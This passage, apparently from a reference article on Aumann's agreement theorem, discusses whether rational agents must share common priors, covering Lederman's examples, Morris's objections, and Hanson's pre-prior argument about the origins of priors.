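These examples refute the claim that people who share a prior and update rationally cannot agree to disagree. They explain real disagreements less well, because Odds's two priors must lead to exactly the same posterior for E. If the second prior were slightly different, that posterior would reveal which cell the state was in. Lederman admits that his finite examples feel artificial, and suggests that in more natural cases people would be uncertain over a range of possible priors.

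### The dispute over common priors

In a 1998 paper, Aumann described the common prior assumption as the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". Some philosophers defend a similar thesis called Uniqueness, which says that a given body of evidence permits only one fully rational attitude to any claim.

Stephen Morris argued against the common prior assumption in 1995. He thought the most compelling objection might be that people with a common prior could never publicly disagree about anything, whereas apparently rational people often do. He also asked why economists accept unexplained differences in people's tastes but not in their priors, when standard decision theory treats both as personal.

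Lederman's examples weaken the first of these objections but do not affect the comparison with tastes. Scientists who have debated a question for decades may share a prior without having common knowledge that they do, so their disagreement does not prove that their priors differ. The examples do not support common priors either, since different priors would explain the disagreement more simply.

Hanson defended common priors in a different way in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), by asking what people should believe about where their priors came from. Suppose two siblings have the same information about a new business. One gives it a 70% chance of success and the other 40%, and both believe that one of them inherited genes for optimism by chance. Hanson represents beliefs about these origins with a "pre-prior" and requires each person's prior to equal their pre-prior conditioned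 on the priors that everyone received.

The optimist's pre-prior must then give success a probability of 70% if the lottery went as it did. If the lottery had gone the other way, the optimist would have had the pessimist's prior, so the same pre-prior must give success a probability of 40% given that result. But if the lottery had nothing to do with the business, its result cannot affect the probability of success, so the two figures must be equal. The siblings can therefore keep different priors only if each thinks their own prior is connected to the truth in a way the other's is not. Even if their pre-priors differ, they must have the same prior if they agree closely enough about how their priors arose.

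This argument does not assume that people start with the same opinions, so it is harder to dismiss than one that appeals only to equal information. Its weak point is the requirement that links priors to pre-priors. Nobody has held a pre-prior, and someone who considers priors as personal as tastes can deny that a prior needs to be justified by beliefs about its origin. But people often lose confidence in an opinion when they learn they hold it only because of how they were brought up, and Hanson's requirement explains why this is reasonable.
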